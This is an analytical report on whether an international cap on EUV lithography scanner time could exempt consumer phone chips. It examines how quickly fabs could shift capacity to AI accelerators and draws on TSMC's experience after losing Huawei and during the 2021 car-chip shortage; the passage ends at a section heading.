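# Moving EUV scanner time between consumer chips and AI chips, and whether a production cap could exempt consumer chips

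## Why a cap on EUV lithography raises the question of exempting consumer chips

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns on computer chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines. Chip factories use them to make phone and laptop processors as well as AI accelerators, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Some people who want an international limit on AI think these machines are a good place to apply it. Anyone designing such a limit has to decide whether to exempt chips for phones and PCs. If those chips are exempt, a factory might use its phone-chip capacity to make AI chips instead.

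### How a factory prints a chip

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disk of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. The factory (a "fab") builds many copies of one chip, called dies, side by side on the wafer and then saws them apart. A wafer holds several hundred phone dies or roughly sixty of the largest AI dies.

A fab builds a chip's circuit in layers. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists seven steps for each layer. The fab deposits a material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, bakes and develops the film to fix the pattern, and etches away the excess material. It may then bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties, before stripping off the remaining film. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take up to six months and hundreds of steps.

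The pattern comes from a mask (also called a reticle), a plate that carries one layer of one chip design, so a phone processor and an AI accelerator need different sets of masks even when the same factory makes both. The sequence of steps and materials is called the process, and many designs can share one. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors to other companies' designs, sells processes under names such as N7, N5, N3 and N2. N3 is the "3-nanometer" family, though the number marks a generation and doesn't measure anything on the chip.

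### What an EUV scanner does

The third of those steps, lithography, decides how small the features can be. Engineers estimate the limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers optimizations in the rest of the process. A shorter wavelength or a larger aperture gives finer features. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines work at 193 nanometers and above, while EUV scanners work at 13.5 nanometers, as ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* explains. EUV scanners also use mirrors where DUV machines use lenses. The light picks up the pattern as it reflects off the mask. Further mirrors then shrink the pattern on its way to the wafer, as Works in Progress' *The world's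 most complex machine* describes. ASML's newest "High-NA" scanners keep the same wavelength but raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the formula makes the smallest feature 40% smaller if k₁ stays the same.

Fabs still print most layers of an advanced chip with DUV machines and use EUV for the most intricate ones. EUV scanner time is therefore a separate input, measured in the hours a scanner is available to expose wafers, that a regulator could in principle meter. ASML rates its current mainstream model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers per hour, and each pass exposes one layer. If a process had 20 EUV layers, an hour of scanner time would cover the EUV work on at most 11 finished wafers.

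### Why the machines attract people who want to limit AI

EUV scanners are much easier for an inspector to count than chips. ASML is the only company that sells them, and it shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. An ordinary one costs €170 million to €200 million and a High-NA one around €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of these have no known owner.

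Chip fabrication, the next stage, is also concentrated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chip production below 20. But equipment comes before fabs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes control over chipmaking equipment and fab construction as the earliest point in the supply chain where a limit could be enforced.

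Some evidence suggests that withholding EUV machines limits AI chip production. The Dutch government has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, at the urging of the first Trump administration. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, China is on course to make only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies do. The gap isn't due to the EUV ban alone, because the United States and its allies also restrict etching and deposition machines and sales to particular buyers. China made its existing AI chips on older lithography machines, so a cap on EUV alone would miss a small amount of production from the start.

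The count of EUV machines is also not quite as reliable as ASML's monopoly suggests. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one machine had gone missing, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026).

Van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, describes a proposal to slow AI that Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten made in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*. They want ASML's most advanced scanners sold only to organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Van Gerven shares their worry about AI but thinks only international agreements can put meaningful limits on it.

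### Capping machines, hours or chips

"A cap on EUV" could mean several things, and they treat consumers very differently.

One version limits how many scanners ASML may sell, or to whom. This is the easiest to check because it involves only one company, but it is slow. About 95% of all the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a freeze on new sales would leave existing production where it was. Production could even grow under a rule that only counted machines, because newer models are faster. The NXE:3800E exposes 37% more wafers per hour than its predecessor.

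A cap on scanner time would deal with that by metering the hours used, or the wafers exposed, on machines already in fabs. Inspectors would have a much harder job, because they would need the fab's records or some access to the scanners. But they wouldn't have to judge what the wafers are for, since an hour spent on phone processors would count the same as an hour spent on accelerators.

Unlike a cap on EUV lithography, a cap on AI chips applies only to finished accelerators or the dies that go into them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version of this, with export controls that specify which countries and companies may obtain which AI chips and how many. Such a rule exempts phone chips automatically, but it needs a definition of an AI chip, and someone has to check that a fab prints only what it declares.

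*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists restrictions on equipment such as EUV machines separately from fab inspections that hold a factory to a maximum number of chips or to authorized designs. It also describes a complete moratorium on new AI chips. Few detailed plans restrict chip production or fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found caps on chip production in only two, which were also the only two with export controls on fab equipment. Their own analysis set aside consumer GPUs and CPUs and left open whether people could use them to break an agreement. That question concerns the misuse of consumer chips after they leave the factory. A production cap must also account for the factory capacity used to make those chips, because that capacity could make AI chips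 instead.

An exemption, or carve-out, is a clause that leaves a class of products, here consumer chips, outside a cap. A cap on scanner time that exempts everything except AI chips is nearly the same as a cap on AI chips. Under either rule, the exempt lines keep running with trained staff and working scanners, and the fab's owner could use them to print AI chips.

### What phones and AI accelerators share

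How much that matters depends on how much consumer and AI chips share production lines. The overlap is large at TSMC. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, drafting notes for a proposed treaty, most AI chips are made on versions of the 5-nanometer process, and some of the same processes also produce smartphone chips. TSMC's newest process, N2, also serves both markets. On the company's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei attributed N2's planned expansion to strong demand from smartphones as well as from high-performance computing and AI, according to the Chinese transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%*.

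TSMC doesn't publish scanner hours by product. The nearest public figure is the split of its revenue between "high-performance computing" and smartphones. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), those for the third quarter from 张's transcript, and those for a year earlier from TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*. The dollar amounts for each category follow from the percentages.

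| Quarter | TSMC revenue | High-performance computing | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 57% (about $18.9 billion) | 30% (about $9.9 billion) |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 66% (about $26.5 billion) | 22% (about $8.8 billion) |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 68% (about $31.8 billion) | 21% (about $9.8 billion) |

The table's "high-performance computing" category is wider than AI. It includes ordinary server processors, networking chips and, as TweakTown points out, desktop and laptop processors, some of which are consumer chips. The AI share is therefore below 68%, and the consumer share is above 21%. Revenue is also a poor measure of wafer use, since prices differ between products and change over time. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, phone revenue barely moved in dollars while its share fell by nine points, so the falling share doesn't by itself prove that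 TSMC took wafers away from phones. The split also covers all of TSMC's processes, including old ones that don't use EUV. N5, N3 and N2 together brought in 69% of wafer revenue in the third quarter.

A cap on all scanner time would limit production of PC processors and phone chips, and phone chips alone bring TSMC nearly $10 billion a quarter. It would also affect memory, because memory makers now use EUV for more and more layers, as heise online notes. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that rising component prices were already hurting the consumer end of the market, so the cap would come at a bad time for consumers. A government that signed it would have to explain to voters why an agreement about AI had made their phones scarcer. Exempting consumer chips would avoid that problem but leave a large block of EUV capacity outside the limit.

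### Diversion and breakout

A country or company could exploit that block in two ways, and they call for different defenses.

Diversion means secretly using exempt capacity to make the product that the cap limits. For example, a fab could report a month of phone wafers but print some AI accelerators among them. Inspections can prevent this if the chance of detection is high enough to deter the fab's owner.

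Breakout means leaving the agreement openly and using the exempt capacity to make AI chips. Inspectors can't prevent this, since nothing is hidden, and can at most give early warning. The treaty proposal at If Anyone Builds It includes a version of this concern, that a country could join, build up an AI chip supply chain and then withdraw. An exemption could shorten that buildup, since the country would already have fabs running at full volume on phone chips.

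Whether an exemption is tolerable then depends on how fast a fab can move capacity from consumer chips to AI chips, whether an inspector could detect the move, and how much AI hardware that capacity could produce. Speed matters most for breakout, because it determines how long other governments have to respond. They have a year if a fab needs a year to switch from phone chips to accelerators, but if the switch takes a few weeks, they may learn of it only after the first wafers are out. Visibility matters most for diversion and depends on the traces the switch leaves in masks, machine settings, production records and finished wafers.

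How much AI output a factory could gain by diverting scanner time from phones depends on the terms of the cap as much as on the factory. Suppose, very roughly, that TSMC's revenue shares reflect scanner time and that all high-performance computing is AI. If a cap froze AI production at its present level and exempted phones, moving every phone hour to AI would raise AI output by about 31% (phones' 21% share divided by high-performance computing's 68%). If the cap cut AI production to a tenth of its present level, the same phone hours could produce about three times the total the agreement allowed. So the stricter the cap, the more an exemption could undo it. These figures are upper limits, because most printed dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory stacked in layers, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor dies in one unit, before they become accelerators.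 A phone line supplies neither.

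## What a fab changes to print an AI chip instead of a phone chip

Switching is easiest for a fab that already makes a phone processor and an AI accelerator on the same process, because it has masks for both designs and its engineers have tuned the machines for both. The fab can switch a scanner from phone wafers to AI wafers in minutes, but the finished AI wafers take two months or more. Other cases take longer because the fab first has to make masks, convert machines or put up a building.

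### The change at the scanner

Wafers move through a fab in lots of up to 25. When a lot reaches a scanner, the machine loads the mask for that product and layer, along with a recipe of stored settings such as the dose of light and the places on the wafer to expose. It aligns the mask and the wafers, then exposes the wafers one at a time. To print an AI wafer after a phone wafer, the scanner repeats these steps with a different mask and recipe, without any change to its hardware.

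Loading an EUV mask is more delicate than loading a DUV one, because EUV scanners work in a vacuum and a particle on the mask prints a defect on the wafer. *Extremely Clean Handling of EUV Reticles* (Versluis, Fritz and Crowcombe, 2013) describes the sequence. A robot opens the mask's outer case and carries the inner case to an airlock, which pumps out the air. The inner case opens only once it is in the vacuum, and the robot then moves the mask and flips it over. Much of this can happen while the scanner is still processing the previous lot. The ASML patent *Rapid exchange device for lithography reticles* (Lansbergen, Harrold and colleagues, 2018) describes a rotating holder that takes in one mask while it aligns the next and keeps a third position in reserve.

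The best measurements of how long a lot change takes come from older, non-EUV machines. *Scheduling a Real-World Photolithography Area with Constraint Programming* (Deenen, Nuijten and Akcay, 2023) uses data from a fab run by the chipmaker Nexperia. In its largest example, the setup between two lots took 1 to 325 seconds, depending on the machine and the masks, and moving a mask to another machine took 300 seconds. *On the Consequences of Un-modeled Dynamics to the Optimality of Schedules* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) assumes similar times in a simulation, with 210 to 260 seconds to align the mask before the first wafer of every lot. One variant doubles or triples that time when the type of product changes, which gives 7 to 13 minutes.

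A production record suggests EUV scanners aren't much slower to change over. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, reports that one NXE:3600D scanner exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day in February 2022. At its rated speed of 160 wafers an hour, 3,000 wafers take just under 19 hours. That leaves about five hours for everything else, or less than three minutes for each of 120 lots of 25 wafers. This is weak evidence, since the fab may have run many lots in a row with one mask, or used a lower dose of light and exposed wafers faster than the rated speed.

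Current scanners are faster. The NXE:3800E first shipped in 2024 at 195 wafers an hour and can be upgraded to 230, according to Tom's Hardware, which expects a successor faster than 260 wafers an hour around 2027. ASML is also developing a brighter light source that should allow 330 wafers an hour by about 2030, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. At the NXE:3800E's rated 220 wafers an hour, a 25-wafer lot takes just under seven minutes.

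A five-minute changeover after every lot would therefore waste about 40% of the scanner's time. If the fab runs ten lots in a row with the same mask, the loss drops to about 7%, so it has good reason to group its lots. The changeover is hardly an obstacle to moving a scanner permanently from phone chips to AI chips, because the fab loses that time only once. Even a fab that made only phone chips would have to change masks, since each layer of a phone processor needs its own.

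Foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs, change products all the time. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, using 305 technologies. That averages about 42 products per technology, though the newest processes may have fewer. Phone and data-center chips share several of these technologies. TSMC uses N7, N6 and N5P, an improved version of its 5-nanometer process, for both smartphone and high-performance computing products. Deenen and colleagues found that a Nexperia fab also made many products at once and constantly moved masks between machines.

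### What differs on the wafer

The most obvious difference between AI chips and phone chips is die size. A large AI die is close to the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure, while a phone processor is often around 100 square millimeters, so far fewer AI dies fit on a wafer.

Big dies also fail more often, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. A simple model puts the share of dies without defects at

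Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90% of dies measuring 100 square millimeters would be flawless, but only 45% of those measuring 800. SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*, an article by a chip research firm, uses the same defect rate and arrives at 30 flawless dies per wafer for an 800-square-millimeter design. Chip companies can often sell dies with small defects by switching off the damaged part, so the number of usable AI dies may be higher.

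Die size and yield have little effect on scanner time per wafer. A scanner prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, and each rectangle, called an exposure field, measures at most 26 by 33 millimeters, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. ASML bases its speed rating on 96 full fields per wafer, so at 220 wafers an hour each field takes about 0.17 seconds, including its share of wafer-handling time. One AI die of 25 by 32 millimeters nearly fills a field, as do four dies of 12 by 16 millimeters printed together from one mask. The scanner therefore makes almost the same number of exposures per wafer in both cases, and a faulty die takes as long to print as a working one.

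A die that fits the field badly does take more scanner time. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a die 13.5 millimeters wide and 32 long. Two of these don't fit side by side in a 26-millimeter field, so the mask carries only one and almost half of the field is unused. The scanner then makes 1.875 times as many exposures per wafer as it would for the 25-by-32-millimeter die. SemiAnalysis calls this a worst case, and a reader replied that a sensible designer would choose a shape that uses the field's full width, which would cut the penalty to about 10%. The penalty depends on the die's shape, so it could affect a phone chip as easily as an AI chip.

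The wiring can also differ. A stack of metal layers above the transistors carries signals and power, and customers can choose different stacks on the same process. AI accelerators use far more power than phone processors and tend to need more or thicker metal at the top of the stack. Those upper layers are coarse enough for DUV scanners to print, so they add work for those scanners and for the machines that deposit, etch and polish metal, but little for the EUV scanners.

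An hour of EUV time therefore produces roughly as many AI wafers as phone wafers, provided the two designs use the same number of EUV layers and both fill the exposure field well. If a cap on scanner time exempted phone chips, a fab could use the time for each exempt wafer to make about one AI wafer. A lot of 25 wafers would give 750 flawless AI dies at SemiAnalysis's yield, instead of roughly 14,000 flawless phone dies of 100 square millimeters each.

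The size difference might help an inspector, because die outlines are visible on a partly finished wafer, and a die that nearly fills an exposure field is clearly not a phone processor. But companies can also build one large processor from several smaller dies, called chiplets, and join them after production. The dies for an AI processor built this way would be harder to tell from consumer chips by size alone.

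### Qualified machines, masks and the rest of the line

Fabs qualify each scanner for particular groups of products by checking that its results stay within tolerance, so a scanner that can physically print a product may still not be allowed to. *A new CP-approach for a parallel machine scheduling problem with time constraints* (Malapert and Nattaf, 2019) explains that a machine loses its qualification for a product family if it processes nothing from that family for a set time. This is because fabs rely on run-to-run control, in which software uses data from earlier runs to adjust the machine's settings for the next one. Each controller covers one machine and one product family, so its data become outdated when the machine goes too long without processing that family. The machine then needs a qualification run, which is usually time-consuming and sometimes requires an engineer to carry it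 out or approve it manually.

Keeping every machine qualified delays jobs. Malapert and Nattaf work through a small example with ten jobs from three product families on two machines. In the fastest schedule, the jobs' completion times add up to 114 units, but the machines lose three qualifications. Keeping all the qualifications raises the total to 159 units, because the machines have to switch between families more often.

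A fab that has made only phone chips for a year would probably have to requalify some machines before it could make AI chips in volume. The amount of work depends on how the fab defines a product family. If one family covers every design that uses the same layer of the same process, running phone wafers keeps the machines qualified for AI wafers. If families are narrower, a fab that is allowed a small AI quota under the cap could still stay ready by spreading those few lots across many scanners.

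The fab also needs a full set of masks for the AI chip. For a 5-nanometer design, SemiAnalysis counts about a dozen EUV masks and a few dozen more for DUV machines. Because masks are so expensive, the Nexperia fab had only one of each and could print a given layer of a product on only one machine at a time.

A single set of accelerator masks, such as an inspector might find in a phone-chip fab, is enough for very large production. Maas and colleagues reported that 51 EUV scanners each exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2022. If a fab gave every EUV layer of an accelerator its own mask and its own scanner, and each scanner worked at that pace, the fab could print about 41,000 wafers a month with one set of masks. At 30 flawless dies per wafer, that comes to more than a million dies a month.

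The fab's other machines can also limit how many AI wafers it makes. *Hybrid ASP-based multi-objective scheduling of semiconductor manufacturing processes* (El-Kholany, Ali and Gebser, 2023) describes wafers going through several hundred operations on about a hundred groups of machines. Wafers return to many of the same groups repeatedly, so lots at different stages often need the same machines. A fab buys its machines in proportion to the work it expects, so a product with more metal layers can overload some groups while EUV scanners stand idle. Suppose a group of etching machines runs at 95% of its capacity on phone wafers, and each AI wafer needs 10% more etching time. The fab could then replace every 100 phone wafers with only about 96 AI wafers. This loss is small, but a bigger difference between the two designs would increase it. A fab that already makes both products knows where its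 bottlenecks are.

### Why finished chips lag behind the scanner

Cycle time is the time a wafer spends in the fab, from its first step to its last. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines it as the total of processing, waiting and transport time. SemiAnalysis puts it at about 10 weeks for a 5-nanometer chip. El-Kholany and colleagues say it is generally several months, and ASML's upper figure is six months.

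EUV exposure takes up very little of the ten weeks. A 25-wafer lot with a dozen EUV layers needs about 80 minutes of exposure in total at 220 wafers an hour. The lot spends the rest of the time in other machines, moving between them or waiting. Faster scanners or quicker mask changes would therefore hardly get the first AI chips out sooner. Giving AI lots priority would help more because they would wait less, but they would still need every processing step.

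If a fab starts 1,000 wafers a day and has a cycle time of 10 weeks, about 70,000 phone wafers are already in the line on the day it switches to starting AI wafers. Once the fab has printed the first phone layers on these wafers, it can't turn them into accelerators, so it must finish them or throw them away. If it finishes them, it will keep producing phone chips for another 10 weeks and won't finish any AI wafers until then.

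A scanner can switch to AI chips within minutes by changing masks, but for the first weeks most scanners have no AI wafers to print, because the new lots haven't yet reached the layers those scanners print. The AI share of EUV exposures rises gradually as those lots advance. Scrapping the phone wafers would free the scanners at once, but it would speed up the AI wafers only by shortening their queues.

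If a country obeyed the rules until it broke out, its first AI wafers would come out about ten weeks later, and their dies would still need memory and packaging. If it secretly started the wafers ten weeks earlier, it could have finished wafers on the day it broke out. The long cycle time makes that riskier, because the wafers would be in the fab throughout those ten weeks. An inspector who came every two months would visit at least once while any given AI lot was in the line, but would have to pick it out among tens of thousands of phone wafers.

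### How long each kind of switch takes

The table compares a fab that already makes both products with fabs that need more preparation. All its cycle times use SemiAnalysis's figure of 10 weeks, but a more complex process would take longer.

| Starting point | Preparation | Time until AI wafers come out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both designs already in production on one process | New mask and recipe at each scanner: from 1 second to about 13 minutes | About 10 weeks | Deenen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues for the lot change (non-EUV machines); SemiAnalysis for the cycle time |
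| New AI design on a process the fab already runs | Masks, trial wafers and tests | At least 20 weeks from tape-out to the first volume wafers, plus time for masks and tests | Estimate: two of SemiAnalysis's cycle times |
| Capacity moved from another process | Converting and requalifying machines: roughly 6 to 12 months | The conversion plus about 10 weeks | Conversion time plus SemiAnalysis's cycle time |
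| New fab for a new process | Developing the process, building the capacity and raising output | 5 to 7 years to high volume | TSMC |

The estimate for a new design starts at tape-out, when the designer hands over the finished design for mask making. The design then normally goes through the fab at least twice, because the designer tests chips from trial wafers before ordering large numbers. A customer could save time by ordering volume wafers before the test results are in, but would lose them all if the design had a serious fault. The wait is much longer when the process is also new. In July 2026, TSMC's customers were taping out designs for A14, the process that follows N2, and TSMC plans volume production for 2028. That is at least 17 months later, and some of the gap is due to TSMC's work on the process.

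TSMC also moves capacity between processes. It told analysts on its July 2026 earnings call that it was converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer production in Taiwan and sharing capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes. This matters for an exemption because machines that make phone chips on one process could be moved to make AI chips on another.

C.C. Wei's figure of five to seven years for a new fab covers developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume. A new fab for an existing process would take less time because the process is already developed. TSMC is adding three such fabs for its 3-nanometer family, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

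A company could do much of this preparation before breaking any production limit. It could tape out an accelerator, have the masks made and test a few trial wafers under a small legal quota. If it then stored the masks, a fab that had made only phone chips could later start AI wafers almost as quickly as one that had been making both.

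## How fast foundries refilled capacity in 2020 and 2021

Two episodes show how long TSMC took to find new work for its machines or make room on them for urgent orders. In 2020, US export rules forced it to drop Huawei, which had brought in about a seventh of its sales, but TSMC's revenue kept growing. Some of Huawei's chips had been made with EUV scanners. In 2021, carmakers and governments pressed TSMC for more car chips, and it needed at least half a year to ease the shortage. These chips used older processes without EUV, so they are evidence only about planning and cycle time.

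### Huawei's departure

On May 15, 2020, the US Department of Commerce announced rules that stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, without a license. Huawei, which ordered chips for phones, base stations and servers, accounted for 14% of TSMC's 2019 sales, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020).

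On the day of the announcement, TSMC stopped accepting orders from Huawei and stopped starting wafers for it. TSMC told analysts on its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that it planned to ship nothing to Huawei after September 14. Capacity therefore began to open up four months before shipments ended. With a cycle time of ten weeks, wafers that TSMC started for other customers in late May would have been finished in early August, while it could still ship Huawei's last chips. Measuring from September makes the refilling look faster than it was.

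In mid-July, two months after the last Huawei wafer starts, TSMC said some short-term impact was inevitable but it was making good progress in filling the capacity. It expected no trouble filling it even on N5, its newest process at the time. It also forecast growth of more than 20% for 2020, including the effect of the rules, and actual growth was 31%.

The table follows TSMC through the cutoff. Its figures come from the July call, TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) and the *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q1 FY2021 Earnings Call*. Utilization is the share of a fab's capacity in use.

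| Quarter | Huawei | TSMC revenue | N5 share of wafer revenue | Utilization, as TSMC described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | Last wafer starts in May | $10.4 billion | 0% | High |
| Q3 2020 | Last shipments in September | $12.1 billion | 8% | Much higher |
| Q4 2020 | None | $12.7 billion | 20% | Extremely high |
| Q1 2021 | None | About $12.9 billion | 14% | Somewhat lower |

TSMC's monthly sales did dip slightly after the loss of Huawei. TSMC (2020) reported sales of NT$127.6 billion for September. It then reported that sales fell 6.5% in October, the first full month without Huawei, rose 4.7% in November, and fell 6.0% in December. Sales in all three months were still at least 12% higher than in the same months of 2019.

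Sales to other customers more than replaced the sales TSMC lost in China. Zhu (2021) reported for S&P Global that China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22% in the fourth quarter of 2019 to 6% a year later, while North America's rose from 59% to 73%. An analyst on the October call put China's share in the third quarter of 2020 at 23%. On those figures, sales to China fell by about $2 billion between the third and fourth quarters, and sales to everyone else rose by about $2.6 billion, or 28%. Huawei probably accounted for most of the drop, though TSMC also had other customers in China.

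Some of the revenue growth came from N5, which added capacity and sold for much more per wafer than older processes. Wafer shipments also grew, from 10.1 million in 2019 to 12.4 million in 2020, according to TSMC's 2020 annual report, though Huawei was still receiving chips for more than eight months of 2020. TSMC also said that it made some of the fourth quarter's wafers for shipment in the following quarter. A fab can keep its machines busy for a while by building stock ahead of a product launch.

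TSMC was also lucky with the timing. Demand for 5G phones and data-center chips was growing quickly, and its customers were stockpiling because they feared supply disruptions. One analyst on the October call described rival phone makers buying aggressively on the assumption that Huawei would be finished within a year. As Huawei lost phone sales, TSMC in effect got the business back through orders from those rivals.

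### Who took over the 5-nanometer line

N5 is a better test than the company-wide totals because it depended on EUV scanners and had only two large customers. Huawei used N5 for its Kirin 9000 phone processor. The headline of Gizchina's *TSMC's Q3 net profit soars by 36%* credits that chip and Apple's A14 for TSMC's strong third quarter.

With Huawei gone, Apple was the only N5 customer left, the market research firm TrendForce estimated in Evertiq's *Foundry revenue expected to increase by 23.8% YoY in 2020*. Apple was adding orders for Mac processors to those for its phone chips, but TrendForce thought this wasn't enough to replace all of Huawei's orders. It put N5 utilization at 85–90% for the second half of 2020 and expected the same for 2021. It gave a figure of about 90% in a December release on Business Wire.

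Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reported otherwise in September 2020, citing industry sources who said orders for new iPads, iPhones and Macs would keep N5 fully occupied through the end of the year.

TSMC doesn't publish utilization by process, so its accounts can't settle this, but they fit TrendForce's view slightly better. TrendForce's *TSMC Gradually Raises 5nm Capacity* (2020) forecast that N5 utilization wouldn't recover until the second quarter of 2021 because the process had few customers. N5's share of wafer revenue fell to 14% in the first quarter of 2021 and rose to 18% in the second, according to TSMC's *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021). However, Apple buys most heavily before its autumn launches, which could produce the same dip even if the line were full.

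The disputed capacity was large. Digitimes' *Highlights of the day* (2021) forecast that TSMC would have capacity for more than 120,000 N5 wafers a month in the second half of 2021, a third more than in the last quarter of 2020. That implies TSMC had capacity for about 90,000 a month when Huawei left. If 10–15% of this stood idle, TSMC could have made another 9,000 to 13,500 wafers a month.

If TrendForce was right, that last part of the line stayed empty because other companies had no N5 chips ready, so they couldn't use a free scanner in September 2020 however much they wanted chips. TrendForce expected AMD to begin only small trial runs in 2021, and MediaTek, Nvidia and Qualcomm to start volume production on N5 or its successor N4 between late 2021 and 2022.

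More customers were candidates to refill capacity on the older 7-nanometer process, whose original version used no EUV. A foundry forecast for early 2021, posted on TechPowerUp, attributed continued strong demand there to AMD, Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Digitimes reported that MediaTek had obtained extra 6- and 7-nanometer capacity for its 5G phone chips. Even so, 7-nanometer's share of wafer revenue fell from 35% to 29% in the fourth quarter of 2020. If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, 7-nanometer revenue fell by roughly a tenth in dollars, so capacity there may not have been fully refilled either.

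### The car-chip shortage

TSMC's car customers kept cutting their orders through the third quarter of 2020, when its automotive revenue fell 23% from the previous quarter. Their demand came back suddenly in the fourth quarter. By then, other customers' orders had filled many of TSMC's lines, so the car companies had to wait for capacity.

After carmakers and several governments approached TSMC, it said in January 2021 that it would give car chips priority, according to Taiwan News. It then worked with its other customers to adjust delivery schedules and free up wafers. SemiMedia, a trade site, cites reports that TSMC also used "super hot runs", which give urgent lots priority over others in the fab.

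The shortage was worst on the 0.13-micron (130-nanometer), 55-nanometer and 40-nanometer processes. TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts in January that it didn't affect the 7-, 5- or 3-nanometer processes. TSMC couldn't have solved the shortage with spare EUV time, because a 5-nanometer line can't make a car chip designed for a 40-nanometer process unless the chip is redesigned. TSMC did try to ease the shortage by moving some customers from the crowded older processes to newer ones where it had more capacity.

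The clearest measure of the result is TSMC's output of microcontrollers, the small processors that control functions such as brakes and windows. TSMC made about 30% more of them in the first half of 2021 than in the first half of 2020, and it expected an increase of close to 60% for the full year. If the 2020 output was spread evenly over the year, TSMC would have to make nearly 50% more in the second half of 2021 than in the first. So most of the extra chips would come more than six months after TSMC made them a priority.

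The 60% increase also overstates the effort, because part of it was a return to normal after a bad year for car chips in 2020. TSMC said its planned output for 2021 was about 30% above that of 2018, which puts 2020 nearly a fifth below 2018.

In April, Wei expected the shortage to improve in the third quarter, and in July TSMC said its customers' shortage would be "greatly reduced" from that quarter on. The third quarter was six to eight months after the January promise and about nine months after demand recovered. Both statements were forecasts about TSMC's own customers, and they don't show when carmakers had enough chips. TSMC also said a chip takes at least six months to get from production into a car being built, because it passes through several tiers of suppliers.

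### Reading the two cases as a regulator

Huawei's share of the scanners mostly did not stand idle for long. Even by TrendForce's lower estimate, TSMC used at least 85% of its N5 capacity in the half-year when it lost Huawei, one of the process's two big customers. Apple already had finished designs and masks and was producing in volume, so TSMC only had to start more Apple wafers.

The comparison is imperfect because Apple, too, was mostly buying phone chips. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 13% in the fourth quarter of 2020 while its high-performance computing revenue fell 14%, so this was hardly a move toward data centers. The difference matters little for reallocating scanner time, but it matters more once the wafers are finished, because AI dies would still have to wait for memory and packaging.

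If a cap allows a fab to make a few AI accelerators on the same process as its exempt phone chips, the accelerators' designer is in Apple's 2020 position, and output can grow as soon as the fab starts more wafers. If the cap keeps AI designs off that process altogether, a company that wants to break it starts where MediaTek did in 2020, a year or more from volume production, unless it has secretly prepared a design. Inspectors therefore have good reason to track finished designs and mask sets as well as scanners.

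The dispute over N5 also shows that a regulator who relied on company accounts and analysts' estimates could miss a large diversion of capacity to AI chips. Two well-informed outside observers disagreed about whether 9,000 to 13,500 wafers a month were in use at all. At SemiAnalysis's yield of 30 flawless large dies per wafer, that capacity could produce roughly 270,000 to 400,000 AI dies a month. TSMC declined on the October 2020 call to say how N5 revenue was divided between phones and high-performance computing.

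A breakout could go faster than the six to nine months in the car-chip case, leaving other governments less time to respond, because little of that delay came from the machines. TSMC already knew how to make these chips. It spent the time negotiating with customers whose orders filled the lines, then waiting for wafers to go through the fab. A government breaking out of an agreement could skip the negotiations and order the fab to stop starting phone wafers that day, though it would still have to wait out the cycle time.

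A fab's obligations to its phone customers would not be much of a safeguard either. Car chips brought in only about 3% of TSMC's revenue at the end of 2020, but TSMC took wafers from bigger customers to make them after governments asked.

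## TSMC's 3-nanometer lines in 2026: wafers moving from phones to AI

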